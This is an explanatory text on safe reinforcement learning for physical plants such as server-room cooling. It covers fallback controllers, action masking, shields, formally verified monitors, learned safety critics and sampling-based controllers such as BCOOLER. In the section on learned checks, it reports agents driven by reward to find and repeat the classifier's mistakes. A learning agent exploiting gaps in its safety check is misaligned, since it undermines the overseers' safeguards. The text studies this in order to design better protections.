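A fallback controller is a conservative controller that takes over when the learning agent has no safe action or comes near a limit. Unlike a single safe action, it can respond to the state. It also makes checking easier, because instead of finding every safe action, the engineer only has to show that the fallback controller could still keep the system within its limits after the agent's next action. Krasowski and colleagues consider a fallback controller the only feasible way to replace an unsafe action when calculating the whole set of safe actions takes too long.

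For the cart, the fallback is full braking. Suppose the cart is 0.5 m from the wall, moving toward it at 1 m/s, and the agent selects an acceleration of 2 m/s². After one step of 0.1 seconds, the cart would be 0.39 m away at 1.2 m/s and would need 0.36 m to stop, so the controller allows the action. If the agent selects the same acceleration again, the next step would leave the cart 0.26 m away at 1.4 m/s, needing 0.49 m to stop. The controller brakes instead, and the cart stops 3 cm from the wall.

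This example works because the stopping distance is known exactly. On a real plant, somebody has to establish which states the fallback works from. A controller that has run the cooling plant for ten years has been shown to handle the states it normally encounters, but an exploring agent may let the room get much warmer than that before the controller takes over.

### A safe start that grows

*GoSafe* (Baumann, Marco and colleagues, 2021) learns which states a fallback works from. It starts with at least one controller setting that is safe from the usual starting state, which engineers might get from a simulation or their knowledge of the robot. It then finds more safe settings using a limit on how quickly safety can change as the setting changes. For example, if one setting kept the robot 0.5 units away from its constraint, and changing the setting by one unit can reduce that margin by at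 most 2, then every setting within 0.25 units of it is also safe.

An earlier algorithm, SafeOpt, expands only through controller settings in this way, so it cannot cross an unsafe gap to reach a better region. GoSafe also varies the starting state, and so builds a map of states from which it has a safe backup controller. It can then try settings that may be unsafe, because the backup takes over if the robot approaches the edge of the mapped region.

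Baumann and colleagues tested the algorithm on a real Furuta pendulum, a pole that a motor balances by swinging a horizontal arm. The algorithm tuned two numbers in the controller. It ran 20 iterations of SafeOpt, spent 100 mapping starting states, and then searched more widely. During the wider search, the backup controller had to end most experiments early. Over several runs the pole never dropped, and the algorithm found a second safe region with a slightly better controller. A competing method that only discourages likely failures found a similar controller after 28 iterations and 10 drops in one run, and after 18 iterations and 7 drops in another.

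This is unusually good evidence because the experiment ran on real hardware with no constraint violations. The formal guarantee, though, is only that the whole run will be safe with a probability the designer chooses. It requires known bounds on how quickly safety changes and a formula for the width of the confidence intervals, but the experiment replaced that formula with a fixed setting. The experiment also tuned only two numbers, which is a much smaller problem than training a neural network with thousands.

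### Pretraining in a simulator

If no fallback controller is available, an agent may be able to learn one in simulation, where crashes do no harm. In *Learning to explore when mistakes are not allowed*, Pecqueux-Guézénec, Doncieux and Perrin-Gilbert (2025) train two separate policies. The first learns in simulation to avoid failure and return to a stable state, and it can practise from any situation because the simulator can be reset to any state. The second then learns to reach a range of goals, with the first available to take over.

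Deciding when to switch is the difficult part. One neural network estimates how long the safety policy would need to return to a stable state. That time is infinite if recovery is impossible, but a network produces smooth estimates and tends to blur the jump from finite to infinite, so states just beyond recovery can look safe. The method therefore adds a second network, which estimates the closest the system will come to failure. Both networks predict a range of outcomes, so the switch can depend on, say, the worst 10% of them.

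Pecqueux-Guézénec and colleagues tested the method on a Skydio X2 drone and a cart balancing a pole. Neither has an emergency stop, and doing nothing leads to failure in both. They offer no theoretical guarantee. They report that the method reduces mistakes to a minimum, but do not claim that it eliminates them, and they analyse how it fails. The method relies on the system behaving the same way everywhere, so that a drone that has learned to stay level in one place can do so in another. A gust of wind near a building would break that assumption. Both phases took place in simulation, so the experiments do not test whether the safety policy would work on a real drone.

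## Removing unsafe actions from a finite list

Suppose that the fan in the cooling plant has only five speeds: 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100%. A controller can then check every speed before the agent chooses one. This is pruning, also known as masking, and at each step it goes as follows:

1. List the actions.
2. Run the safety check on each action in the present state.
3. Delete the actions that fail.
4. Rescale the probabilities of the remaining actions so that they add up to 1.
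5. Draw an action using the new probabilities.

If no action is left after step 3, the fallback controller takes over.

Krasowski and colleagues give a formula for the masked policy, which is equivalent to

π_m(a | s) = φ(s, a) π(a | s) / Σ φ(s, b) π(b | s),

where π is the agent's original policy, φ is 1 for an action that passes the check and 0 for one that fails, and the sum runs over every action b on the list. Suppose the policy gives the five speeds probabilities of 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1, and the servers are so busy that 20% and 40% are unsafe. The other three probabilities add up to 0.7. Dividing each by 0.7 gives 0.571 for a speed of 60%, 0.286 for 80% and 0.143 for 100%. A speed of 60% is still twice as likely as 80%, so the agent keeps its preferences among the safe actions.

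If all five speeds fail the safety check, the formula divides zero by zero, but ordinary code can hide this error. A neural network usually gives each action a score, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. *Dynamic Interval Restrictions on Action Spaces in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes the common shortcut of adding a large negative number to the scores of forbidden actions, which makes their probabilities almost zero. When every action fails, the program adds the same number to every score. Softmax depends only on the differences between scores, so the probabilities don't change and the agent acts as if there were no safety check. The program needs a separate test for an empty list of safe actions.

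### Masking what the agent learns

DQN has no probabilities to rescale. It takes the action with the highest Q value among those that pass the check, and when it explores, it draws a random action from the same shortened list. This keeps unsafe actions off the plant, but the agent may still learn badly. DQN adjusts Q(s, a) towards a target that contains a maximum of its own:

target = r + γ max Q(s′, a′).

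If this maximum covers all five speeds, the value of letting the room warm to 26.8 °C includes the energy the agent could save there by running the fan at 20%. But the check removes 20% in that state, and the agent may have to run the fan at full speed. The agent will keep letting the room warm up to get a saving it can never have. The maximum in the target must therefore cover only the actions that pass the check in s′.

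Another reason to mask the target is that the agent never takes the deleted actions, so it can't correct their Q values. Values learned from fixed data can be too high for actions outside that data, and *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (2020) builds on an algorithm that deliberately keeps its estimates low for this reason. Masking the target removes the deleted actions' values from the calculation.

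*Deep Constrained Q-learning* (Kalweit, Huegle and colleagues, 2020) shows the effect with a small decision tree. One branch offers a reward of 3, but the path to it goes through an unsafe state, and the only safe path in that branch gives a reward of 1. The other branch is safe and gives 2. An agent that masks unsafe actions only when choosing what to do values the first branch at 3, so it enters that branch, cannot take the unsafe path and gets 1. If the agent also masks them in the Q-learning target, it values the first branch at 1, so it chooses the second and gets 2.

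They also compared the two kinds of masking in a simulation of motorway driving, where the car could stay in lane, move left or move right. Besides avoiding unsafe lane changes, the car had to keep right where possible and change lanes at most twice in ten seconds. All agents learned from the same 500,000 recorded transitions. The agent that masked only its choices never changed lane in any of its ten training runs. The agent that also masked the target drove close to its desired speed and was the only one to satisfy all the constraints at every step. A randomly exploring policy had collected the data in the simulator, so the experiment doesn't test safety during learning. *Safe-Support Q-Learning* (2026) also restricts the policy that collects the data. That policy must be random enough to explore the safe states, but it doesn't have to perform well.

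The same issue arises in policy-gradient algorithms, which adjust the probabilities of actions directly. *Gym-μRTS* (2021) calls masking "naive" when a program applies the mask to choose an action but ignores it in the update, so the policy being updated is not the one that chose the action. *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (2020) proves that the update is valid if it uses the masked probabilities. This update leaves the scores of the deleted actions unchanged.

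### Safety checks calculated from a model

Pruning can only be as safe as its safety check. One way to get a reliable check is to calculate it from a model of the physical system. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) do this before learning starts and call the result a shield. Their method requires a simplified model of the environment with a finite number of states, and a safety rule written in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what must always or never happen.

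Their algorithm treats safety as a game. In each round, the environment makes any move the model permits, and the controller responds with an action. The controller loses if the system ever breaks the rule. The model's viability kernel is the set of states from which the controller can guarantee that it never loses. The shield permits only actions that are certain to keep the system inside this set.

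One of the paper's examples is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres and must neither overflow nor run dry. Water flows in at 1 to 2 litres per second when the inlet valve is open, and flows out at 0 to 1 litre per second. To limit wear, the valve must stay in each new position for at least three seconds. At 97 litres, a check that looks one second ahead would allow the valve to open, because the level could reach only 99. But the valve would have to stay open, and after another second the level could be 101. The shield doesn't let the valve open above 93 litres, since three seconds of inflow can add 6 litres. It also keeps an open valve from closing while the tank holds less than 4 litres. The game for this tank has 602 states, and the algorithm computed the shield in less than a second.

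Alshiekh and colleagues prove that the shield always leaves the agent at least one action and that the system never breaks the rule, however the agent learns. This guarantee holds only while the model's assumptions do. If the inlet could deliver 2.5 litres a second, the shield would still permit opening the valve at 93 litres, which could bring the level to 100.5. Alshiekh and colleagues call the need for a model the main downside of their approach, but argue that it is unavoidable when the safe actions depend on the state, because otherwise nobody knows which actions to forbid.

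The same shield can also act after the agent has chosen, replacing an unsafe action with a safe one. Here the agent can submit a ranked list of actions, and the shield picks the highest-ranked safe one. This is useful for adding a shield to a finished policy without retraining it.

In a simulated driving task, a DQN agent chose among eight headings while a shield kept it away from the walls. The shielded car never crashed, while an unshielded one was still crashing at the end of training. These are small problems, though, and according to Krasowski and colleagues, the time needed to construct such a shield grows exponentially with the number of states. More recent research also builds shields on models learned from data, as in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), but errors in the learned model can cause errors in the shield.

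### Monitors from a mathematical proof

Fulton and Platzer (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods*, keep the list of actions finite but let the state be continuous. An engineer describes the physics with differential equations and the controller as a set of permitted choices. The engineer then uses a theorem prover, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to show that no sequence of permitted choices leads to an unsafe state. Another program uses this proof to derive two tests that run while the agent learns. The controller monitor removes any action that the proof does not cover in the current state. The model monitor checks whether the last change of state agrees with the equations.

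The model monitor addresses the weakness of the water-tank shield because it can detect that the model is wrong, but only after the plant has behaved unexpectedly, which may be too late. Surprisingly, when the monitor detects an error, Fulton and Platzer's algorithm lets the agent take any action, because the proof no longer applies. That may be sensible for a car in a situation its designers never imagined. In a server room it would be better to switch to the fallback controller, although a wrong model may also weaken the reasons for trusting the fallback.

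They proved that every state the agent reaches during learning is safe if the model is accurate. They tested the method on a simulated car that follows another and can brake, accelerate or hold its relative speed. After 100,000 training steps, they ran the learned policy from each of 12,848 starting states. The policy trained with monitors never crashed, while an ordinary Q-learning policy crashed from 10,492 of them. But the monitored policy fell too far behind the other car from 12,375 starting states and followed it properly from only 473, or about 4%. The ordinary policy followed it properly from only 72.

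Fulton and Platzer then violated the theorem's assumption by shifting the car's relative position by two units in 5% of steps. The number of starting states from which the monitored policies crashed rose from zero to between three and seven, depending on the length of training. Ordinary Q-learning still crashed from over a thousand times as many.

### Safety checks learned from data

Without a good enough model of the plant, an engineer can train a classifier on the plant's log to estimate the probability that an action will cause a violation. The controller then deletes any action whose estimate is above a threshold. This is the kind of pruning that Dalal and colleagues meant.

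Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, tested learned pruning on three Atari games, where the actions form a short list. They defined a catastrophe in each game, such as shooting one's own barriers in Space Invaders. A person watched a new agent play a slowed-down game for 4.5 hours and blocked every action that was about to cause a catastrophe. The researchers then trained a neural network to imitate the person's decisions, and it supervised the agent for another 12 to 24 hours. They set a low threshold for blocking because missing a catastrophe was worse than blocking a harmless action. This was a slight variation on pruning, because the network replaced each blocked action with a safe one instead of rescaling the probabilities.

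In Pong and Space Invaders, the agents had no catastrophes and still learned to play well. In Road Runner, where the dangers were more varied, the death rate fell from one every 200 frames to one every 10,000. Without any supervision, agents had more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. A classifier can therefore be enough when the danger is simple and easy to see, but even a short list of actions doesn't guarantee that it will prevent every catastrophe.

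At best, a learned check has a measured error rate. That rate applies only to states and actions like those in the test data, but a learning agent moves away from them. In the cooling plant, the reward makes this worse because dangerously low fan speeds save the most energy. If the classifier wrongly passes one, the reward pushes the agent to find the mistake and repeat it. Saunders and colleagues observed something similar in Road Runner, where the agent found situations that the network misclassified. Lowering the threshold reduces such mistakes but also removes more safe actions. If it is lowered far enough, the fallback controller runs the plant most of the time.

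The log may also contain too few violations to measure the classifier's error rate. If it contains 30 and the classifier recognises all of them, the true miss rate could still be almost 10%. Saunders and colleagues avoided this problem by having a person label dangerous actions before they did any harm. An engineer could label fan speeds in the same way, but predicting that a room will overheat is much harder than seeing that a paddle is about to enter a forbidden zone.

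Many plants have plenty of data but little variety in it. Suppose the old controller used 20% fan speed only on cool nights when the servers were idle. Every log entry at 20% is safe, and none comes from a hot afternoon. The classifier has to extrapolate to hot afternoons, and it may well label 20% safe there. In the log, the fan always ran at 100% on hot afternoons, including any when the room overheated anyway, so the classifier might even learn to remove 100%, the only speed that could help.

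A cautious designer could treat only the logged state-action pairs as safe. *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (2026) similarly starts by treating demonstrated pairs as safe and all others as uncertain. But an agent limited to logged pairs can't improve much on the controller that produced the log if that controller always took the same action in the same state.

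If the label records only whether the next reading broke the limit, the classifier will pass actions that make a later violation unavoidable, such as those that leave the cart unable to stop. In their Atari experiments, Saunders and colleagues included only catastrophes that the agent could still avoid at the last moment. They left out events such as losing a point in Pong, where the decisive mistake may come hundreds of frames earlier.

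An engineer could instead label an action unsafe if a violation follows within, say, half an hour. But the actions taken during that half hour also affect whether a violation occurs. In a log from the old controller, a safe label means that the old controller kept the room cool afterwards. The agent can rely on that label only if the old controller is ready to take over again.

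## Why pruning does not carry over to continuous actions

If the fan can run at any speed from 0 to 100%, there is no finite list of speeds to prune. A controller that knows every speed from 60% up is safe can still exclude the infinitely many lower speeds with one comparison, so the infinite number of candidate actions, which Dalal and colleagues blame, does not by itself make pruning hard. Pruning becomes hard when the controller can only find safe actions by checking them one at a time, and much harder when each action consists of many numbers.

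When actions are continuous, some steps of the finite procedure take too long, which a faster computer or a better algorithm might fix. Other steps magnify the errors of a learned safety check, and more computation doesn't correct those errors. Neither problem makes safe learning impossible.

### Checking every action

Suppose that a server room has six cooling units, each with a fan and a valve, so an action consists of 12 numbers. Rounding each number to one of 10 levels gives 10¹² combinations. At one check per microsecond, checking them all takes more than 11 days, but the plant needs a new action every few minutes. With a budget of 100,000 checks per step, the grid can have only

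100,000^(1/12) ≈ 2.6

levels per number. In practice this means two levels, such as low and high, because three would already need 3¹² = 531,441 checks.

A small plant doesn't have this problem. One fan and one valve, each adjusted in steps of 1%, give 101 × 101 = 10,201 combinations, which the same computer can check in about a hundredth of a second. Some important decisions in a cooling plant are also whole numbers. *Semi-analytical Industrial Cooling System Model for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes the number of running chillers as the most important control, because chillers use the most power. Each chiller's temperature setting is a real number, so a controller could prune unsafe chiller counts from a list and use another method for the temperatures, as long as it accounts for how the counts and temperatures affect each other.

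A coarse grid can also miss every safe action. Suppose two fans keep the air pressure within its limits only if their speeds add up to between 105 and 115%. If each fan has the five speeds 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100%, every sum is a multiple of 20, so no pair passes the check. The fallback controller takes over even though running both fans at 55% would be safe. A fine enough grid would include that action but would need more checks.

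Few experiments measure how much rounding reduces performance when safety constraints apply. Krasowski and colleagues describe a comparison by Wang (2022) for self-driving cars, in which an agent choosing from a pruned list of actions reached its goal less often than one whose continuous actions were corrected to safe ones. The list had only three actions, which Krasowski and colleagues suggest may explain the result. They also cite a driving study by Brosowsky and colleagues (2021) in which agents learned slightly faster with masking than with correction. Neither result is much evidence of how well a grid with thousands of actions would work.

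### Settings that depend on each other

A controller could avoid the huge grid of combinations by pruning each setting separately. Twelve settings with ten levels each need only 120 checks. This works if the safety of one setting doesn't depend on the others, but when several fans cool the same room, the safe speed for one depends on the speeds of the others.

Suppose the room with the two five-speed fans now stays cool only if their speeds add up to at least 120%. Of the 25 pairs of speeds, 15 are safe. Running the first fan at 20% is safe only if the second runs at 100%. If each fan has a separate list of allowed speeds, removing 20% from the first list loses this safe pair, but keeping it means the second list can contain only 100%. The two lists permit the most safe pairs, without permitting an unsafe one, when each contains 60, 80 and 100%. They then permit nine of the 15 safe pairs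 and exclude others, such as 40% and 80%.

Stolz, Krasowski and colleagues (2024) met this problem in *Excluding the Irrelevant* with a simulated quadrotor (a drone with four propellers) moving in a vertical plane. Its vertical movement depended on the sum of two action values, and its rotation depended on their difference. When they tried to describe the safe actions with a separate range for each value, the calculation often had no solution.

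Separate ranges also exclude most of the permitted actions when many motors share one power supply. In another of their simulations, a walking robot had six motors, and the squares of the six commands could add up to no more than a fixed limit, so the permitted actions formed a six-dimensional ball. The largest set of separate ranges that fits inside this ball contains less than 6% of its volume. With 12 motors, it would contain about 0.1%.

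A controller could instead choose the numbers in order and prune each list according to the choices already made. After setting the first fan to 20%, it would delete every setting but 100% for the second. But before it permits 20% for the first fan, it has to check that the others still have a safe setting, which with 12 numbers means searching through settings of the other 11.

### What a single check reveals

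A controller with a list of five speeds can find every safe one by checking each in turn. If speed is continuous, finding that 50% is unsafe doesn't show where the safe speeds begin or which one is closest to 50%.

For a single fan, if more speed is always safer, repeatedly halving the range locates the boundary between safe and unsafe speeds to within one percentage point in seven checks. But if the fan also vibrates dangerously between 85 and 90%, the safe speeds form two separate ranges, and the halving search can miss the gap between them. With two settings, the boundary is a curve, and with 12 it is an 11-dimensional surface that no short sequence of yes-or-no answers can map.

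A check that returns a number is more useful. If the model predicts 27.6 °C at the next reading, the predicted temperature is 0.6 °C too warm, and the slope of the prediction shows which settings to change. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (2026) does this with a safety critic, a neural network that estimates future safety. The method uses the critic to make the smallest change that brings an unsafe action back within the predicted limits, rather than rejecting the action.

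Numerical predictions also make it possible to use smoothness, the best reply to the argument from infinity. In most physical systems, nearby actions have similar effects. Suppose that changing any one of the 12 settings by one percentage point changes the next temperature reading by at most 0.01 °C. If an action has a predicted reading of 26.4 °C, the margin is 0.6 °C. All 12 settings can then move by up to five points in any direction, because

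12 × 5 × 0.01 = 0.6.

One check has therefore covered infinitely many actions. Covering the whole action space would still take about 10¹² checks, because a box that spans a tenth of the range in each of 12 dimensions fills only a trillionth of the space. But the agent needs only one action that is safe and works well, and it can search for one near an action it already knows.

Smoothness can also make the effects of continuous actions easier to learn from data than those of discrete actions. Readings at fan speeds of 55% and 65% help predict what will happen at 60%. If the choice is between turning on pump A, B or C, data on the first two may be almost no help in predicting the effect of the third. Dalal and colleagues deliberately rely on the smoothness of physical quantities.

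The argument is weaker where the plant changes abruptly, for example when a relief valve opens or a robot's foot hits the ground. Even if the plant is smooth, a model of it may not be. Dalal and colleagues point out that a neural network may have no reasonable bound on how fast its output can change. A controller that assumes the plant's 0.01 °C per point may therefore be wrong about the network's predictions. If it uses the network's own bound instead, each check may cover only a very small range of actions.

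Dalal and colleagues first tried a general neural network that took the state and the action as inputs, before settling on a model that is linear in the action. They corrected unsafe actions by gradient descent, repeatedly adjusting the action in the direction that most reduced a score combining distance from the original action with a penalty for predicted violations. They report that this made the actions safe, but they had to run the descent at every step. It was slow and numerically unstable because the safety signal was far more sensitive to some settings than to others. It could also stop at a local minimum, an action that is better than its neighbours but not the best available. These problems are mostly computational, which suggests that the general approach was inconvenient but not hopeless.

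### Rescaling the policy and maximising Q

After deleting unsafe actions from a list, the controller divides the remaining probabilities by their sum. With continuous actions, the policy is a probability density, and the sum becomes an integral:

π_m(a | s) = φ(s, a) π(a | s) / Z(s), where Z(s) = ∫ φ(s, b) π(b | s) db.

Here φ is again 1 for a safe action and 0 for an unsafe one. Z is usually easy to compute for a single fan. If the policy is a bell curve centred on 50% with a standard deviation of 10 points, and speeds from 60% up are safe, then Z is about 0.16. The controller cuts off the curve below 60% and multiplies the rest by about 6.3. In several dimensions, the safe region may have an irregular shape, and the integral for Z generally has no formula.

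Stolz and colleagues tested this kind of masking with safe sets that they could describe geometrically. They drew each action with a random walk inside the safe set. Each step picked a random direction and then a random point along it, weighted by the policy's density. The walk took N³ steps for an action of N numbers, so six numbers needed 216 steps and 12 would need 1,728. On the walking robot with six motors, computation took about 170 times as long as with ordinary training. Three other methods of keeping actions inside the permitted set took at most 2.7 times as long. Stolz and colleagues left the random walk out of their results for that robot because it was too slow.

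A controller can draw from the rescaled policy without calculating Z. It draws an action from the original policy, discards it if it fails the check, and draws again. This is called rejection sampling, and the accepted actions have exactly the distribution in the formula. The integral returns when the agent learns, though, because policy-gradient algorithms use the slope of the logarithm of the policy:

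∇ log π_m(a | s) = ∇ log π(a | s) − ∇ log Z(s).

Changing the policy changes how much of its probability lies in the safe region, so the last term is not zero. Stolz and colleagues treated Z as a constant because they had no practical way to calculate its gradient. They suspect this simplification caused the slightly slower learning they saw with this mask.

Algorithms based on Q have a similar problem. On a list, the agent can sort the actions by value and take the best one that passes. With continuous actions, it has to solve

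maximise Q(s, a) over all a with φ(s, a) = 1.

If Q is a neural network, it can have many peaks, and the safe region can have any shape. A policy network like the one in DDPG learns to output a high-value action, but it doesn't provide an alternative if that action is unsafe. The learning target needs the highest Q-value among the safe actions in the next state, so the agent has to solve this maximization for every stored transition it learns from as well as for every action it takes. Approximate solutions are common, and a poor one may only reduce the reward, provided that the final action passes a reliable safety check.

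### Waiting for a safe draw

Rejection sampling needs nothing but a yes-or-no check, and the safe region can have any shape. Its weakness is that safe draws may be very rare. If half of each of 12 ranges is safe, independently of the others, the share of uniform random draws that pass is

(1/2)¹² = 1/4,096.

A controller that stops after 100 draws has a 2.4% chance of finding a safe action. With 100,000 draws, it would find about 24 on average. But in Zhan's server room, where an action consists of 22 numbers, even 100,000 draws have only a 2.4% chance of producing a safe one.

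This example somewhat overstates the problem with rejection sampling. If the ranges are independent, the controller can sample each number separately until it passes, which takes about two draws per number and 24 in total. Starvation is a serious problem when the settings depend on each other and the controller has to test them together, as with the walking robot's power limit. With six motors, the permitted ball fills about 8% of the box, so a uniform draw passes after about 12 attempts on average. The average would be about 3,100 attempts with 12 motors and about 570 million with 22.

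Starvation may not be a problem in lower dimensions. In the three other tasks of Stolz and colleagues, where actions had two to four dimensions, the safe set filled between 25% and 70% of the action space on average, so four draws or fewer would usually be enough to find a safe action.

A trained policy also doesn't draw uniformly. If it has learned to put 99% of its draws for each of the 12 numbers in the safe half, about 89% of its complete actions pass. *Efficient Action-Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Acceptance-Rejection Method and Augmented MDPs* (Hung, Sun and Hsieh, 2025) trains a policy to favor actions that pass. Whenever the check rejects an action, the program records an imaginary transition in which the state stays the same and the agent receives a penalty. The rejected action never reaches the equipment, so the agent can learn from the penalty without violating a constraint.

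Hung and colleagues tested the method on simulated robots and on tasks such as distributing bicycles among stations. After training, between 72 and 100% of the policy's draws were valid, depending on the task, compared with 0 to 97% for two methods that relied on correcting invalid actions afterwards. However, formulas defined the valid actions in these tasks, so the check made no prediction errors. Hung and colleagues also warn that the policy may produce almost no valid actions early in training, so the sampling could go on indefinitely. A controller on a real plant therefore needs a limit on the number of draws and a fallback if it reaches that limit.

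### Rejection sampling with a learned safety critic

If no formula describes the safe actions, a safety critic can provide the check. Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to be Safe*, trained one in much the same way as an ordinary Q function. Its value is 1 in a state that counts as a failure. In any other state,

Q_safe(s, a) = expected value of γ Q_safe(s′, a′).

The result is an estimate of the probability of a future failure, with later failures discounted. The controller draws several actions from the policy, discards those whose estimated risk is above a threshold, and picks one of the rest. If none passes, it takes the action with the lowest estimated risk.

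The discount can make a dangerous action look safe if the failure is far enough away. With γ = 0.9, a certain failure 20 steps away has a value of 0.12, so a threshold of 0.15 would allow the action that leads to it. This is harmless if the agent can still avoid the failure when the estimate rises, but by then the cart from the earlier examples may be going too fast to stop. *FAITH* (2026) also uses a discount to train a safety critic for systems with many state variables. The paper gives the discount and approximation errors as reasons to treat the critic as a practical estimate and not a formal certificate.

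Srinivasan and colleagues first trained the critic on an easier task in which failures were acceptable, then used it while the agent learned a new task. In a simulated navigation task with a narrow bridge between lava pits, the agent fell in about 1% of cases during this second phase. A simulated four-legged robot that had learned to walk at 0.3 metres per second then learned to walk at 0.4. It fell about 5% of the time, while the same algorithm without a critic fell about three times as often. This is a useful reduction but far from zero violations. Srinivasan and colleagues also prove a safety guarantee, but the proof assumes that the critic is exact and that its training data cover the states and actions in the new task. They state that they made these assumptions for the analysis and not for the experiments.

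*Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* trains the critic to overestimate risk. The controller samples up to 100 actions and takes the one with the lowest estimated risk, even if that risk is above the threshold. In simulated robot tasks, this reduced failures by up to half compared with earlier methods. With the permitted probability of failure set to zero, quite a few failures still occurred early in training, which the paper attributes mainly to errors in the critic at that stage.

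When the permitted probability is zero, the formula gives a threshold of zero or less, depending on how many failures occurred in the previous round of training. A critic that estimated even a tiny risk for every action would then reject them all, and the controller would always run the least risky of its 100 draws, however dangerous that action was.

Some of these failures would occur even with discrete actions. The critic learns about danger only from failures, so an agent choosing among five speeds would also have to fail a few times.

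### Picking the best of many candidates

Drawing more candidates makes it more likely that the controller will find a safe action, but it also gives a learned check more opportunities to make a mistake. Suppose that the check wrongly passes 1% of unsafe actions and that its errors are independent. If a short list contains two unsafe actions, the chance that at least one passes is

1 − 0.99² ≈ 0.02,

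or about 2%. If a controller draws 100,000 candidates and half of them are unsafe, about 500 unsafe actions pass.

The actions that pass include 50,000 safe candidates and the 500 mistakes, so a controller that chose among them at random would take an unsafe action about 1% of the time. But a controller normally chooses the action with the best predicted reward. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), the live cooling system of Luo and colleagues picks the action with the lowest predicted energy use from those that pass its constraints. Unsafe actions often save the most energy. If every unsafe action in the example has a better predicted reward than every safe one, the controller is almost certain to choose one of the 500 mistakes.

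A real network's errors are correlated. If it wrongly passes a fan speed of 41%, it will probably pass 41.1% as well. Suppose the 50,000 unsafe candidates fall into 20 groups of 2,500, and the check gives the same answer for every action in a group. The chance of at least one mistake is then about 18%, much lower than with independent errors, but each mistake lets through 2,500 unsafe actions. The controller may also repeat a mistake whenever the plant returns to a similar state.

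The check is also more likely to be wrong about the actions the controller uses it for. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) describes a critic trained on data from a policy whose only goal is safety. If a robot's task involves a bag, this policy may never grasp the bag, so the critic learns little about what happens when the robot drags it along the table. Yet the controller uses the critic to check these actions once the robot starts its task.

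More computing power can make this problem worse because a better search finds more of the check's mistakes. To keep the chance of any mistake among 50,000 unsafe candidates to 2%, an engineer needs a check with a false-safe rate of about 1 in 2.5 million, assuming independent errors. Demonstrating that rate with 95% confidence would take about 7.5 million unsafe test cases without a single mistake, and the log of a carefully operated plant won't contain that many.

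Rounding the actions to a finite list doesn't solve this either, because checking a list of 100,000 actions would allow just as many errors. The list that Dalal and colleagues had in mind is safer partly because it is short. A controller can reduce the risk by drawing fewer candidates, staying close to logged actions, or adding a safety margin to the predicted limit, but each of these also excludes some good actions.

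### Harder but not impossible

If a verified calculation never passes an unsafe action, the controller is equally safe whether it checks two candidates or 100,000. Krasowski and colleagues tested this case on a simulated quadrotor with six state variables and two action variables. They calculated a control-invariant set from a model with bounded disturbances, and used the same set to protect two algorithms with discrete actions and three with continuous actions. All the protected agents stayed safe throughout training, while the unprotected ones did not.

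This is direct evidence that continuous actions don't in themselves rule out zero-violation learning. It doesn't show how much rounding reduces reward, because the main comparisons average the discrete and continuous algorithms together. It also doesn't show that the same calculation would work for a large plant. Krasowski and colleagues say that converting the safe set into a list of inequalities takes too much computation for systems with many more dimensions. They also describe masking for discrete and continuous actions as "not easily transferable" into each other, so an engineer can't simply reuse the program that prunes a list of discrete actions.

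Sometimes no action is safe, as when a cart is already too close to the wall to stop. Continuous actions do not cause this problem, and replacing the continuous force with a list of five forces would not help.

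## Keeping pruning by sampling candidates or describing the safe set

A controller can still prune continuous actions without checking each of the infinitely many options. One way is to draw many candidates at each step, check them all and choose from those that pass. Another is to calculate the set of safe actions as a geometric shape and restrict the policy to it. Engineers have run the first method on real cooling plants. The second can give a stronger guarantee, but the main experiments with it were in simulation.

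### Live tests on two cooling plants

Luo and colleagues, from DeepMind, Google and the building-equipment company Trane, tested sampling at two sites with their algorithm, BCOOLER. One site was a chiller plant, which supplies cold water for air conditioning, on a university campus. The other served a commercial building with a shopping centre, restaurants, apartments and a clinic. A rule-based program already ran the plant at each site, and the team kept it as the fallback controller.

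Every five minutes, BCOOLER reads 50 sensor values and chooses 12 settings. At one site, seven of these were real numbers, such as the target water temperature of each chiller, and five were whole numbers, such as how many cooling towers to run. BCOOLER sends these settings as targets, and ordinary controllers adjust the equipment to meet them.

Even the seven real numbers change only in fixed steps, because the equipment can't follow finer instructions. A program could therefore list every action in principle, but the list would be too long to check. Four values for each real number would give 4⁷ = 16,384 combinations, and the whole-number settings multiply this by 432, to about 7 million.

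The agent had to respect 59 constraints on the settings and 24 on later sensor readings. The program can compare a setting with its limit before sending it, but checking a limit on a later reading, which is an outcome constraint, requires predicting that reading.

### How BCOOLER picks an action

The program builds its candidates one setting at a time and drops a partial combination as soon as it breaks a constraint on the settings. For example, if one pump can deliver at most 2,000 gallons a minute, the program never adds a higher flow to a combination with a single pump, so it skips every complete action that contains both. Choosing settings in order can lead to a dead end, where no allowed value is left for a later setting. BCOOLER carries many partial combinations forward at once, so a dead end removes only one of them.

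For each real-valued setting, the program samples mostly small changes from the current value and a few larger ones. It draws the size of each change from a log-uniform distribution, which gives each doubling in size the same probability. If the allowed changes run from half a degree to four degrees, a third of the draws fall between half a degree and one degree, a third between one and two, and a third between two and four. The agent can then make fine adjustments without a fine grid over the whole range, but it has few candidates to choose from if the plant suddenly needs a large change.

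The search typically produces around 100,000 complete actions. If it produces more, the program keeps a random selection of about that size.

Ten neural networks then evaluate every candidate. They have the same structure but start from different random weights and are trained on the data in different orders. Each network predicts the plant's energy use and the 24 constrained readings. If a reading has an upper limit, the network predicts its highest value in the next 15 minutes, and if it has a lower limit, its lowest value.

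A candidate stays on the list only if, for every upper limit u,

μ + ασ ≤ u,

where μ is the average of the ten predictions, σ is their standard deviation, and α sets the size of the safety margin. Luo and colleagues used α = 1. In the server room with a limit of 27 °C, a candidate with an average prediction of 26.5 °C and a standard deviation of 0.3 °C would pass, because the sum is 26.8 °C. One with an average of 26.7 °C and a standard deviation of 0.4 °C would fail. For a lower limit, the margin has to point the other way.

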